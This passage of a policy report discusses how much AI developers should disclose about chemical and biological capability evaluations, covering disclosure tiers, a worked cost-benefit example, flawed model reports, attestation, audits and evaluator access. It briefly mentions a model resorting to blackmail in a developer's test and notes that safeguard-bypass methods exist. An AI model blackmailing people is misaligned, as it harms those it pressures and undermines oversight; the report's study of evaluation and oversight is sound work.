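| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific field; outline of methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks: government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; elicitation methods\* |
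| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, others who need the information for a decision, such as evaluators and national security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; details of training data; private datasets |

The tiers follow a precautionary rule that information goes to a wider audience only if it is very unlikely to create an information hazard or an attention hazard there. Anyone who wants to publish has to argue that it is safe, and doubt counts in favour of withholding. Taken literally, the rule could block almost any disclosure, since even a risk rating might attract an attacker.

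The Forum applies it less literally and wants companies to publish benchmark accuracy and overall risk levels, with and without safeguards. It also wants reports to include one example question from each benchmark, with any hazardous detail removed, and human comparison scores, which it thinks would probably not increase the risk. A company that withholds these things as information hazards therefore needs a reason beyond its industry's general guidance.

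The second tier includes much of what an outside scientist would need to check a result, including some of the detail that developers are meant to report under the STREAM standard. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation methods to be public, but there was not enough agreement. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as tool use. For the most severe threats, the Forum would keep full threat models mostly private even within the trusted networks.

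Some of the withholding in the third tier has little to do with weapons. The Forum gives "proprietary concerns" as one reason for keeping training data secret, alongside misuse and attention hazards. It also lets companies keep private datasets in this tier simply because they are proprietary.

The Forum allows details of specific weaknesses to be shared more widely after the developer has fixed the problem or after a set period, for example 12 months. A deadline prevents a company from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it. But it could also mean that a working method is shared too early, if it still succeeds on other companies' models when the deadline passes.

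Under the proposal, disclosure depends on what a test finds. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders then have more reason to check the claim and the evidence is less likely to contain harmful information.

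This works best for models that are far from the threshold. A claim that a borderline model falls below the threshold, such as Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5, needs close checking, but the evidence for it may be nearly as sensitive as evidence that the model had crossed it.

### A worked example

The precautionary rule is based only on the harm that publication might cause. Publication can also prevent harm if outside reviewers find mistakes that the developer missed. The following example uses invented numbers.

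Suppose that publishing a set of results raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in a million. The expected loss is 1 life a year:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

Suppose also that the developer wrongly rules a model safe 5% of the time, and that outsiders who read the published results catch an extra 20% of these mistakes. Outside review then corrects 1% of all rulings (0.05 × 0.20). The value of these corrections depends on how dangerous an uncaught mistake is.

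| Rise in the yearly chance of the attack from an uncaught mistake | Expected deaths a year from the mistake | Lives that review saves a year, averaged over all rulings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | Withhold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Publish |

In this example, publishing is worthwhile only if an uncaught mistake is at least a hundred times as dangerous as publication. The ratio could be that high, because a mistaken ruling could give millions of users access to a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while a published table might help hardly anyone do harm.

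The million deaths appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. If the attack killed ten million people instead, the expected harm from publication and the expected benefit of review would both be ten times as large. The size of a possible pandemic is therefore a reason to take the decision seriously, but it does not by itself favour secrecy. It would do so only if the attacks made more likely by publication were worse than those made more likely by a mistaken ruling.

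Irreversibility favours withholding. Suppose the published details stay useful to attackers for ten years, while a mistaken ruling matters for only one year before a new model replaces the old one. Publication would then cause 10 deaths in total, and review would save only 10 lives even in the most dangerous case in the table, so publishing would no longer have an advantage.

A developer can also make this calculation separately for each part of its results. Publishing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards might raise the chance of an attack by far more than one in a million. The number of questions in a benchmark adds almost no risk, so even a slight improvement in outside review would justify publishing it.

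## The case for publishing more

People who want developers to publish more rarely want them to publish everything. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of ISED, Canada's industry ministry, the Canadian AI Safety Institute says anyone who tests a model should aim for maximum transparency, with three exceptions. Two concern danger to the public: datasets that contain safety-critical information and findings about how to attack a model. The third is test questions that could end up in training data.

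Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they built and checked it, and could add invented examples. The institute also wants them to publish their scoring method, the model's settings, any conflicts of interest and a margin of error. In its example, a score of 83 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

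Under the Frontier Model Forum's precautionary rule, a developer needs a reason to publish, whereas under the Canadian default it needs a reason to withhold. The two may differ little in practice for tests of biological misuse, because the institute would withhold anything in the method or questions that could help a malicious actor, and a nervous developer could decide that this covers a great deal.

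Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, also makes an exception for biology. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, he asks developers to publish their tasks and methods unless doing so would be dangerous. If it would be, he asks them to publish a small subset and offer more to governments, auditors and other developers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that security can justify some secrecy, but criticizes companies for often leaving out even basic facts about their methods and scores.

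OpenAI published the method of a biological test in some detail in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and GPT-4. McCaslin and colleagues cite the paper as an example of how a developer can publish a test question with the sensitive parts removed.

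### Outsiders find mistakes

In September 2024, OpenAI rated its model o1-preview Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. OpenAI had found that the model could help experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help novices. A High rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before release.

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI was developing a wet-lab test but released the model before finishing it, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti argued that a multiple-choice test can rule out a dangerous ability only if it is clearly easier than helping a real novice and the model clearly fails it.

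| Test | o1-preview's score | Experts' score | Righetti's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: errors in laboratory protocols | 81% | about 79%, with internet search | The model did about as well as experts, which OpenAI did not mention |
| Tacit knowledge: details that papers leave out | 69.1%, near-final version | not published | Without an expert score, nobody can tell whether the model failed |
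| Cloning Scenarios: planning work with DNA | 39.4%, near-final version | 60%, with specialist software | The model had no such software, and the test is only loosely related to weapons |

Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." He didn't need any hazardous information to reach this view. The paper that introduced ProtocolQA had already published the expert score, probably the most awkward number for OpenAI. He also noticed that four of the five models on the cloning test had scored exactly 39.4%, which seemed unlikely to be chance.

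Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make his analysis possible and noted that other companies published much less. The company that discloses the most also gives its critics the most to work with, which is uncomfortable for developers.

His post also drew a comment from the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, who reported that two older models had scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA but 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench. Two models can therefore look nearly equal on one benchmark and far apart on another.

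In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman found similar problems across the industry. His clearest examples came from outside biology. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities turned out to be right, but the company had based it on bad evidence. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts.

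Ho and Berg caught a smaller mistake in Anthropic's model report for Claude 4. Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart, because its model had passed the expert score. But the best score by any model was then only 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. They also had to guess how Anthropic calculated the "raw uplift" of 0.8 in its bioweapons trial. Their best guess was:

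raw uplift = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ score with the model

If the score with the model is five times the score without it, dividing the difference by the score with the model gives (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8, which matches Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic could have published this formula without telling an attacker anything about biology.

Developers can reply that outsiders lack context and may misread what they see. After Anthropic disclosed that a model had resorted to blackmail in a test, Fortune (2025) argued for more transparency but warned against turning every safety problem into a "salacious headline". Stein-Perlman accepts that some of the choices he criticises may be better than they look, but replies that the companies haven't explained them. Outsiders often lack context because the developer left it out, and supplying it is the better remedy when it contains no dangerous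 biology.

### How an easier test hid o3's progress

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which the format of a test changed the result. OpenAI had given the Virology Capabilities Test to its model o3 and the older o1, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

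OpenAI had used multiple-choice questions with a single correct answer. In SecureBio's version, several statements can be correct, and the model must select all of them and no others. A model with patchy knowledge can often answer a single-answer question by recognising the true statement or eliminating the rest, but it gets the multiple-answer question wrong if it misjudges even one statement.

Suppose each question has k statements and the model judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is:

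P = q^k

If a question requires a model to judge five statements correctly, a model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets 0.81^5, or about 35%, of the questions right. A model that judges 85% correctly gets about 44%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the harder form can turn a small difference in knowledge into a clear difference in score.

Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest score the easier form could measure. This is plausible, but 59% would be a low maximum. About four in ten questions would have to be faulty or too hard for both models, and Ho and Berg considered a 50% error rate implausible for a test that experts had reviewed so thoroughly.

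Chance could also easily have made a real gain of a few points look like a tie. SecureBio says the test has 322 questions, and a score of 59% on that many has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. OpenAI's report gave no confidence intervals for this test and used an early version with slightly different questions, which makes the comparison less exact.

The format also affects comparisons with people. The expert average of 22.1% comes from the harder form, so it isn't comparable with o3's 59% on the easier one. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that on the same form as the experts, o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialities. The easier form therefore hid o3's progress over o1 and made its lead over experts look too large. Reed and colleagues also mixed the two forms when they compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with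 experts, but they disclosed this.

OpenAI had no obvious intention to mislead. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI stated which form of the test it had used. Without that detail, a reader who saw 59% from OpenAI and 44% from SecureBio might have concluded that SecureBio had failed to get the model's best performance. But disclosure alone did not uncover the gain, and SecureBio had to run the test again. Readers needed the phrase "single select multiple choice" to understand the discrepancy, and it is about as harmless as anything in a model report.

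### What a developer can gain from secrecy

A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. Ho and Berg therefore thought companies might have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find. A company could publicly call its model safe enough after either a weak test or an alarming result that it kept hidden. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared AI companies to students who grade their own homework.

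Stein-Perlman gave an example from Anthropic. When the company released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was no longer valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models scored below the threshold on the same benchmark, but it did not repeat the warning. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, but outsiders could notice it only because the earlier statement was public.

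The timing of disclosure can also suit the company. Transformer reported that OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could be sure that the company had tested the model.

An incentive to hide results is not evidence that a company has hidden them. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold for them, but it could no longer rule this out. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. A company that cared only about avoiding costs would have been more likely to use the uncertainty as a reason not to apply the protections.

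Critics often support the argument about incentives with examples from other industries. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and that tobacco companies used flawed research to promote smoking as safe for decades. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, which exposed many patients to heart risks. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* uses the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to identify four kinds of practice that can obscure the risks of AI. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* also compares AI companies to the tobacco industry, arguing that they do much of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about the results.

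*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that commenters objected to its historical comparisons with tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They thought AI companies were more cooperative because they publish safety reports and invite red-teaming. This is a fair point about the companies that do so, but most of that cooperation was voluntary at the time, and companies could reduce it when it became inconvenient.

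A more serious problem with the analogy is that these companies had no security reason for secrecy, whereas an AI developer sometimes does. Publishing Merck's data would have protected patients without helping anyone do harm, and the same is true of the evidence on smoking and diesel fumes. The scandals are good evidence that companies conceal damaging facts when they have a lot to lose, but not evidence of how much of a biological test is safe to publish.

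The analogy with Merck's data works well for an expert comparison score or a margin of error, which might embarrass the AI company but would be of little use to an attacker. It works much less well for a detailed answer key on dangerous viruses, which could help an attacker.

The Volkswagen case also shows a limit of publication. The company manipulated the tests, so a longer report from Volkswagen would only have contained more misleading numbers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) makes the same comparison when it warns that a developer could train a model on the test questions to pass an outside audit. Outsiders would have to run new tests to catch that kind of cheating.

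### Governments and defenders need time to prepare

Transformer argues that when a company learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. Wildeford wants developers to disclose major capabilities when they notice them, so the public has more time to prepare. McCaslin and colleagues add that good reporting can prevent too much caution as well as too little, and gives others time to develop safeguards and defensive technology. They think reporting matters most for models with openly released weights, since a developer often can't reverse the release.

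Some useful warnings contain no technical detail. Claude 3 had not triggered any of Anthropic's hard CBRN tests, but Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months. Officials could use a forecast like that to plan, while an attacker would learn from it only that models were improving.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, whose author was encouraging the testing group ARC Evals to share more, argues that such information significantly improves society's ability to handle risks from AI, but calls the issue "certainly not straightforward". Rival developers can also read published results, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that a developer who learns it is falling behind might sacrifice safety to catch up. It reasons that dangerous capabilities often rise with a model's general ability. If so, rivals can already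 estimate their position from ordinary public benchmarks, and a biological score would add little.

Government institutes have disagreed about how much to publish. American and British institutes, which both had a duty to protect the public and no product to sell, tested OpenAI's o1 for biological capabilities before its release. The American institute published an overview through NIST, the US standards agency, and reported that o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice research questions. The British institute decided not to publish its biological findings at that time.

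The need to prepare is a strong reason to inform officials but a weaker one to inform the public, since a developer can warn a government privately. But developers have promised little. Under its framework, Google aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Google decides which information is relevant, and this "may" include test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this commitment half marks and found no promise to publish evaluation reports when models are deployed.

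Private warnings can also miss people who would act on them. A hospital, a university laboratory or a company that makes DNA to order may have no contact with the officials who receive these warnings. These defenders would seldom need the details of a test, but they could use a plain statement of the kinds of tasks that models have recently learned to do.

### When a developer claims its model is not dangerous

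The Frontier Model Forum noted that some experts want more openness about inability claims, in which a developer states that its model lacks a dangerous capability. The evidence for such a claim should be fairly harmless to publish if the claim is true, and the developer may be relying on the claim to release the model without strong safeguards.

Developers sometimes published little evidence for their safety claims. Google DeepMind claimed in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman objected that the company had published results from only six multiple-choice tests, had given no human scores for comparison, and had not said what result would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI described its own models as close to the High threshold. Stein-Perlman found that o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of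 the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and that OpenAI had not explained why it still considered the model below the threshold.

A claim that a model lacks a harmful capability can be wrong, however, and the evidence for it may then be dangerous to publish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. A developer might publish a model's answers because it considers them useless, and a skilled reader might then find something valuable in them. The problem is somewhat circular, because the answers are safe to publish only if the claim is true, and outsiders want to see them to find out whether it is.

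The developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing evidence that would be safe to release even if its claim about the model were false. This includes expert scores, the number of attempts and the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The test questions and answers may not be safe to release, because an answer key written by specialists is just as useful to an attacker when the model gets every question wrong.

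A list of failed tests could also show an attacker where a model still falls short. The attacker could then look for a human specialist to do those steps, or try them again on the next model. The risk is greater if the developer lists narrow tasks than if it publishes a single score for laboratory troubleshooting. But an attacker could learn much the same by trying harmless versions of the tasks, although that would take time and some expertise.

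This argument now applies to fewer claims than it did in early 2025. By August of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, as Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. They had come to rely on filters to block harmful answers and on security to prevent theft of the models. Outsiders who want to check those protections need evidence about how people get past them, which is much riskier to publish than a low score.

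Developers still claim that their models lack the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did so when it decided that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, and OpenAI does so when it rates a model High instead of Critical.

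## The case for confidential access by vetted outsiders

Evidence about how people get past a model's safeguards is risky to publish, but a developer can still show it to a few people outside the company. Supporters of confidential access accept that some test results are information hazards. This is a good reason to withhold the results from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government scientist or an independent evaluator who has agreed to keep them secret.

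*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot judge how far to trust an AI company from public disclosures alone, because many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Companies in other industries already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their networks.

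The withheld material is often what a reviewer needs most. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes how outsiders could repeat a developer's test to check the result. They may need the exact prompts and scoring rubric to do so. With the withheld material, outsiders could also judge whether a test of laboratory protocols covers a real obstacle to making a weapon, which they cannot do from a percentage score.

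The proposals range from handing over a single missing detail to giving evaluators a desk in the developer's office.

### Attestation under STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to let outsiders judge, from the model report alone, how much a chemical or biological benchmark proves. It grew out of a checklist that Righetti, a co-author, had made for analysing such reports. A report gets one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

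Developers shouldn't lose points for keeping dangerous details private, so the standard lets them share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, instead of publishing them. The developer confirms in the model report that it has shared this specific information. The body then writes an attestation, a statement about the withheld material, which the developer includes in the report.

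McCaslin and colleagues mean, for example, detailed information about critical parts of an attack, or about specific pathogens if that information is not widely known. Because the developer has to confirm which information it shared, it could not rely on one general note about redactions like the one in Anthropic's safeguards report.

The standard includes an invented test question to show how much a developer can black out. The question asks for a laboratory protocol involving a pathogen whose name is missing, but readers can still see the four things an answer must cover and the type of laboratory the model should assume. In the sample answer, labels replace the dangerous text and give its length, for example four protocol steps of about 600 words. According to a note, the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and its level of detail is typical of the test.

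Readers learn that the test demands long, practical instructions and that the published example is not unusually hard or easy. An outside scientist could object that a novice might be unable to carry out even good instructions from a model. But readers cannot tell whether the sample answer is correct or whether the omitted pathogen is a plausible weapon. A body with the right experts could judge both after seeing the full question.

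If an institute attests only that it received the questions, the public learns almost nothing. The attestation would be more useful if the institute also stated how many questions its experts read, whether the questions fit the threat model and whether the experts agreed with the grading.

An attestation would suit OpenAI's exercise with the two pandemic experts. An institute could read their internal report and state whether it supports OpenAI's published verdict. However, STREAM's first version is for benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues expect red-teaming to need further criteria.

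The developer chooses the independent body. If it chooses a government institute, the state vets the staff and pays their salaries, so they do not depend on the developer for money. The attestation needs no technical detail, so it is safe to publish. The main risk of a leak is in how the developer sends the material and how the institute stores it.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test. A badly designed test can still get full marks if readers have enough information to notice the flaws. When an attestation replaces part of that information, the independent body may be the only reader who can notice them. If it checks only whether the developer's description is accurate, the flaws may go unnoticed.

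### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules on redaction

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes AEF-1's requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess what they are testing.

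SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard and has published the rules it follows to meet it, along with some of its own. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge some aspect of the model, SecureBio has to say so in its public report.

Before publishing its report, SecureBio sends it to the developer, which can point out confidential business information for removal but has no authority to hide a poor result. SecureBio itself decides which biology is too dangerous to publish. It withholds material that appears in the BioTIER refusal set, or that it judges hazardous after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments.

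Under its redaction policy, Anthropic decides both what is a trade secret and what is dangerous. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, has no model to sell, so it has less reason to call an embarrassing result an information hazard. A developer could still call the result a trade secret, but it would have to make that argument to an evaluator who had seen the result.

Whenever SecureBio redacts something, it indicates whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Suppose a report concludes that a model is good at laboratory troubleshooting, and the redacted passage contains the only task on which the model beat experts. Readers who know that the redaction is material won't expect the visible evidence alone to support the conclusion. If the redaction is immaterial, they can judge the conclusion from what remains.

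SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and does other assessments for free. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the results. When public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

Evaluators also need to keep test answers secret from developers, who could train their next models on them. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks to itself and gives companies only summary scores on its other private tests. It also adds marker text (canary strings) to its tests and checks for tasks that have leaked. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers have mostly worked on protecting companies' secrets and have often overlooked the evaluators' secrets.

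Normally, when an evaluator tests a model through the company's own interface, the company can read the questions. In August 2026 AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the method also hid Google's secrets from AVERI, though AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. The method could be especially useful in biology, because expert questions about weapons are themselves hazardous and fewer people would need to hold them.

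### Audits and what they can establish

An attestation covers only the material that a developer hands over. If a company never mentions an alarming test, an independent body could still attest to the rest in good faith. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders get deep access to private information and check a company's claims and its wider safety practices. They grade these audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

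| Assurance level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
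| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine a wider range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the first level, an auditor might check that a redacted table of biological scores supports the summary in the model report. At the second level, the auditor might also interview the scientists who ran the tests and ask whether they had run any others. A scientist who remembered an alarming result could then point out that it was missing from the file.

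Neither level can rule out that a company is deliberately deceiving its auditor. Current confidential access is therefore a better remedy for honest mistakes and excessive redaction than for cheating like that in the Volkswagen scandal.

Under the proposal, a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full audit report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. An auditor who has read the full text can also say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic asked METR to do this for its pilot risk report.

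Whether a redaction is reasonable doesn't depend on whether it is material. A working method for getting past a model's filters should stay secret even if the auditor's main conclusion depends on it. There would be no good reason to hide an expert comparison score, even if it made no difference to the conclusion.

To prevent leaks, a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI model could summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would need a way to check that the summary left out nothing important.

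They want a programme to accredit auditors and a body that can withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would also have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit work.

Payment is harder to settle, because an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would reduce this dependence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

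### How much of the model evaluators can use

A reviewer who reads a developer's test results sees only what the company's own testers managed to get out of the model, while evaluators with access to the model can run their own tests. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not say what this means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to three standards in the code.

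| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates, or models that pose little systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
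| AL3 | White-box: they have full access to its internal workings and can train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results | More innovative processes |

Even with black-box access, evaluators may be able to use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions. Deeper access lets them look for abilities that don't show up in its ordinary answers. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability, which matters most when a developer claims its model lacks one.

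The information column covers much of what developers leave out of model reports, such as internal test results and details of the safeguards. Evaluators also need time to use this information. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest time category in the proposal is more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can repeat tests and correct their own mistakes, including those that make a model look more dangerous than it is.

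The risks also grow with access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use an unrestricted model to help with an attack, or learn how to get past a company's filters. An unrestricted model is more hazardous than most written test results because it can answer questions the testers didn't ask. A developer should therefore vet people more strictly before giving them such a model than before showing them a table of scores.

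The proposed precautions include accounts that expire automatically, records of everything evaluators open, and software that lets them study a model without getting a copy. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could hide sensitive data from the evaluators while they run their tests, but this currently requires every party to be online at the same time.

Companies that sign the EU code are responsible for ensuring that outside evaluators are qualified and independent. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model. Draft rules would let it examine the model's weights and have every kind of access the company's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that supports the change. The Commission's evaluators would not need an invitation from the developer, so a company could not restrict access to evaluators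 it expected to be friendly.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. METR did the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessments.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues focus on the risks of companies using AI internally, such as failures to monitor AI agents. But most of their proposed rules could also apply to biological tests. For example, an evaluator could read the raw results of an uplift trial in a locked room at the company, without a copy leaving the company.

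The findings can be published in two formats. A summary report gives the scope of the assessment, the main findings and recommendations, the access evaluators had and the limits of their work. A detailed report adds the methods, the evidence for each finding and any open questions, and can also include the main terms of the agreement with the developer.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. For biological tests, a summary may often be better, because much of the supporting evidence is itself hazardous. A detailed report with most of its evidence redacted would take longer to prepare, and readers might learn little more from it than from a summary.

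The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions to protect security, legal privilege, commercial secrets or another party's confidential information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material. OpenAI had much more power over the report on its Hugging Face incident, because the agreement let it redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

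An exit clause would go further and let the developer block publication of all the findings. The public would still learn when the assessment took place and what it was for. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers could not tell whether the company blocked the report because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues discuss this option but conclude that evaluators need a guarantee that developers cannot block their findings.

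The full evidence for a hazardous finding might never become public, so the evaluators need another way to put pressure on the company. They could take a serious problem to a senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board. If the company still did nothing, the evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

The company can prevent leaks by giving evaluators its own laptops, escorting them to sensitive areas and recording what they open. It can also check their notes before they leave, as secure research centres check the results scientists take away from confidential health data. Evaluators would go through vetting, as nuclear inspectors do. Countries can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. A similar veto would also let an AI company turn away its toughest critics, so it would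 have to give a security reason for each refusal to keep the process credible.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues would bar evaluators from having significant commercial ties to the company or receiving payment that depends on the findings.

### More people would hold the secret

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to leaks, with N as the number of readers and p as each reader's independent chance of leaking a document in a given year. At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the company's full Risk Reports. If 200 readers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1.98% a year. Adding five outside reviewers with the same chance would raise it to 2.03%. A company that already trusts 200 employees with a document would have little basis for arguing that five more readers would make it unsafe.

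The objection is stronger for a finding that only three people know. Five more readers would raise the chance of a leak from 0.03% to 0.08%, still small but more than double. A developer could show such a finding to just one reviewer.

Outsiders may also be more likely to leak than employees, because their computers are less secure or they work for several companies. On-site access reduces the security risk from their computers, and mandatory waiting periods reduce the risk that evaluators take secrets to a competitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could be a smaller risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately. This is less reassuring for biological information, which a person could misuse without changing jobs.

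A court could also force a reviewer to hand over documents. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Reviewers can agree in advance to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has compared the security risks of different kinds of outside access in a report that Google supported.

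In the earlier worked example, publication causes one expected death a year. Suppose that confidential material has a 1% chance of leaking, that a leak would do as much harm as publication, and that vetted reviewers catch half as many mistakes as the public would. In the middle row of the table, where publishing and withholding came out equal, confidential access would then save 0.5 lives a year and lose 0.01. Publishing would still be better in the most dangerous case, where it would save a net 9 lives a year, compared with about 5 for confidential access.

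### The circle of reviewers is small

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a shortage of outside groups that can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A biosecurity reviewer needs to understand weapons, laboratory work and AI testing, and may also need a security clearance.

The same people have also written many of the rules. METR staff contributed to both STREAM and AEF-1. Two SecureBio researchers co-wrote STREAM and, according to the reference list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), AEF-1. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and the papers on access levels and on embedded assessments.

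This overlap is natural in a young field, and people who have tested models know what access they need. But METR and SecureBio stand to gain work and influence if developers adopt these rules. More seriously, people who share the same assumptions could all overlook the same route to a weapon, and no outsider could correct them without seeing the threat model.

Developers could restrict access further by inviting only reviewers they like. The Frontier Model Forum would share sensitive results with "trusted members of the research community", but it does not explain how a researcher becomes trusted or who decides. Righetti found the problems with OpenAI's tests of o1-preview without needing the company's permission. Under a purely confidential system, a critic like him might never see the evidence.

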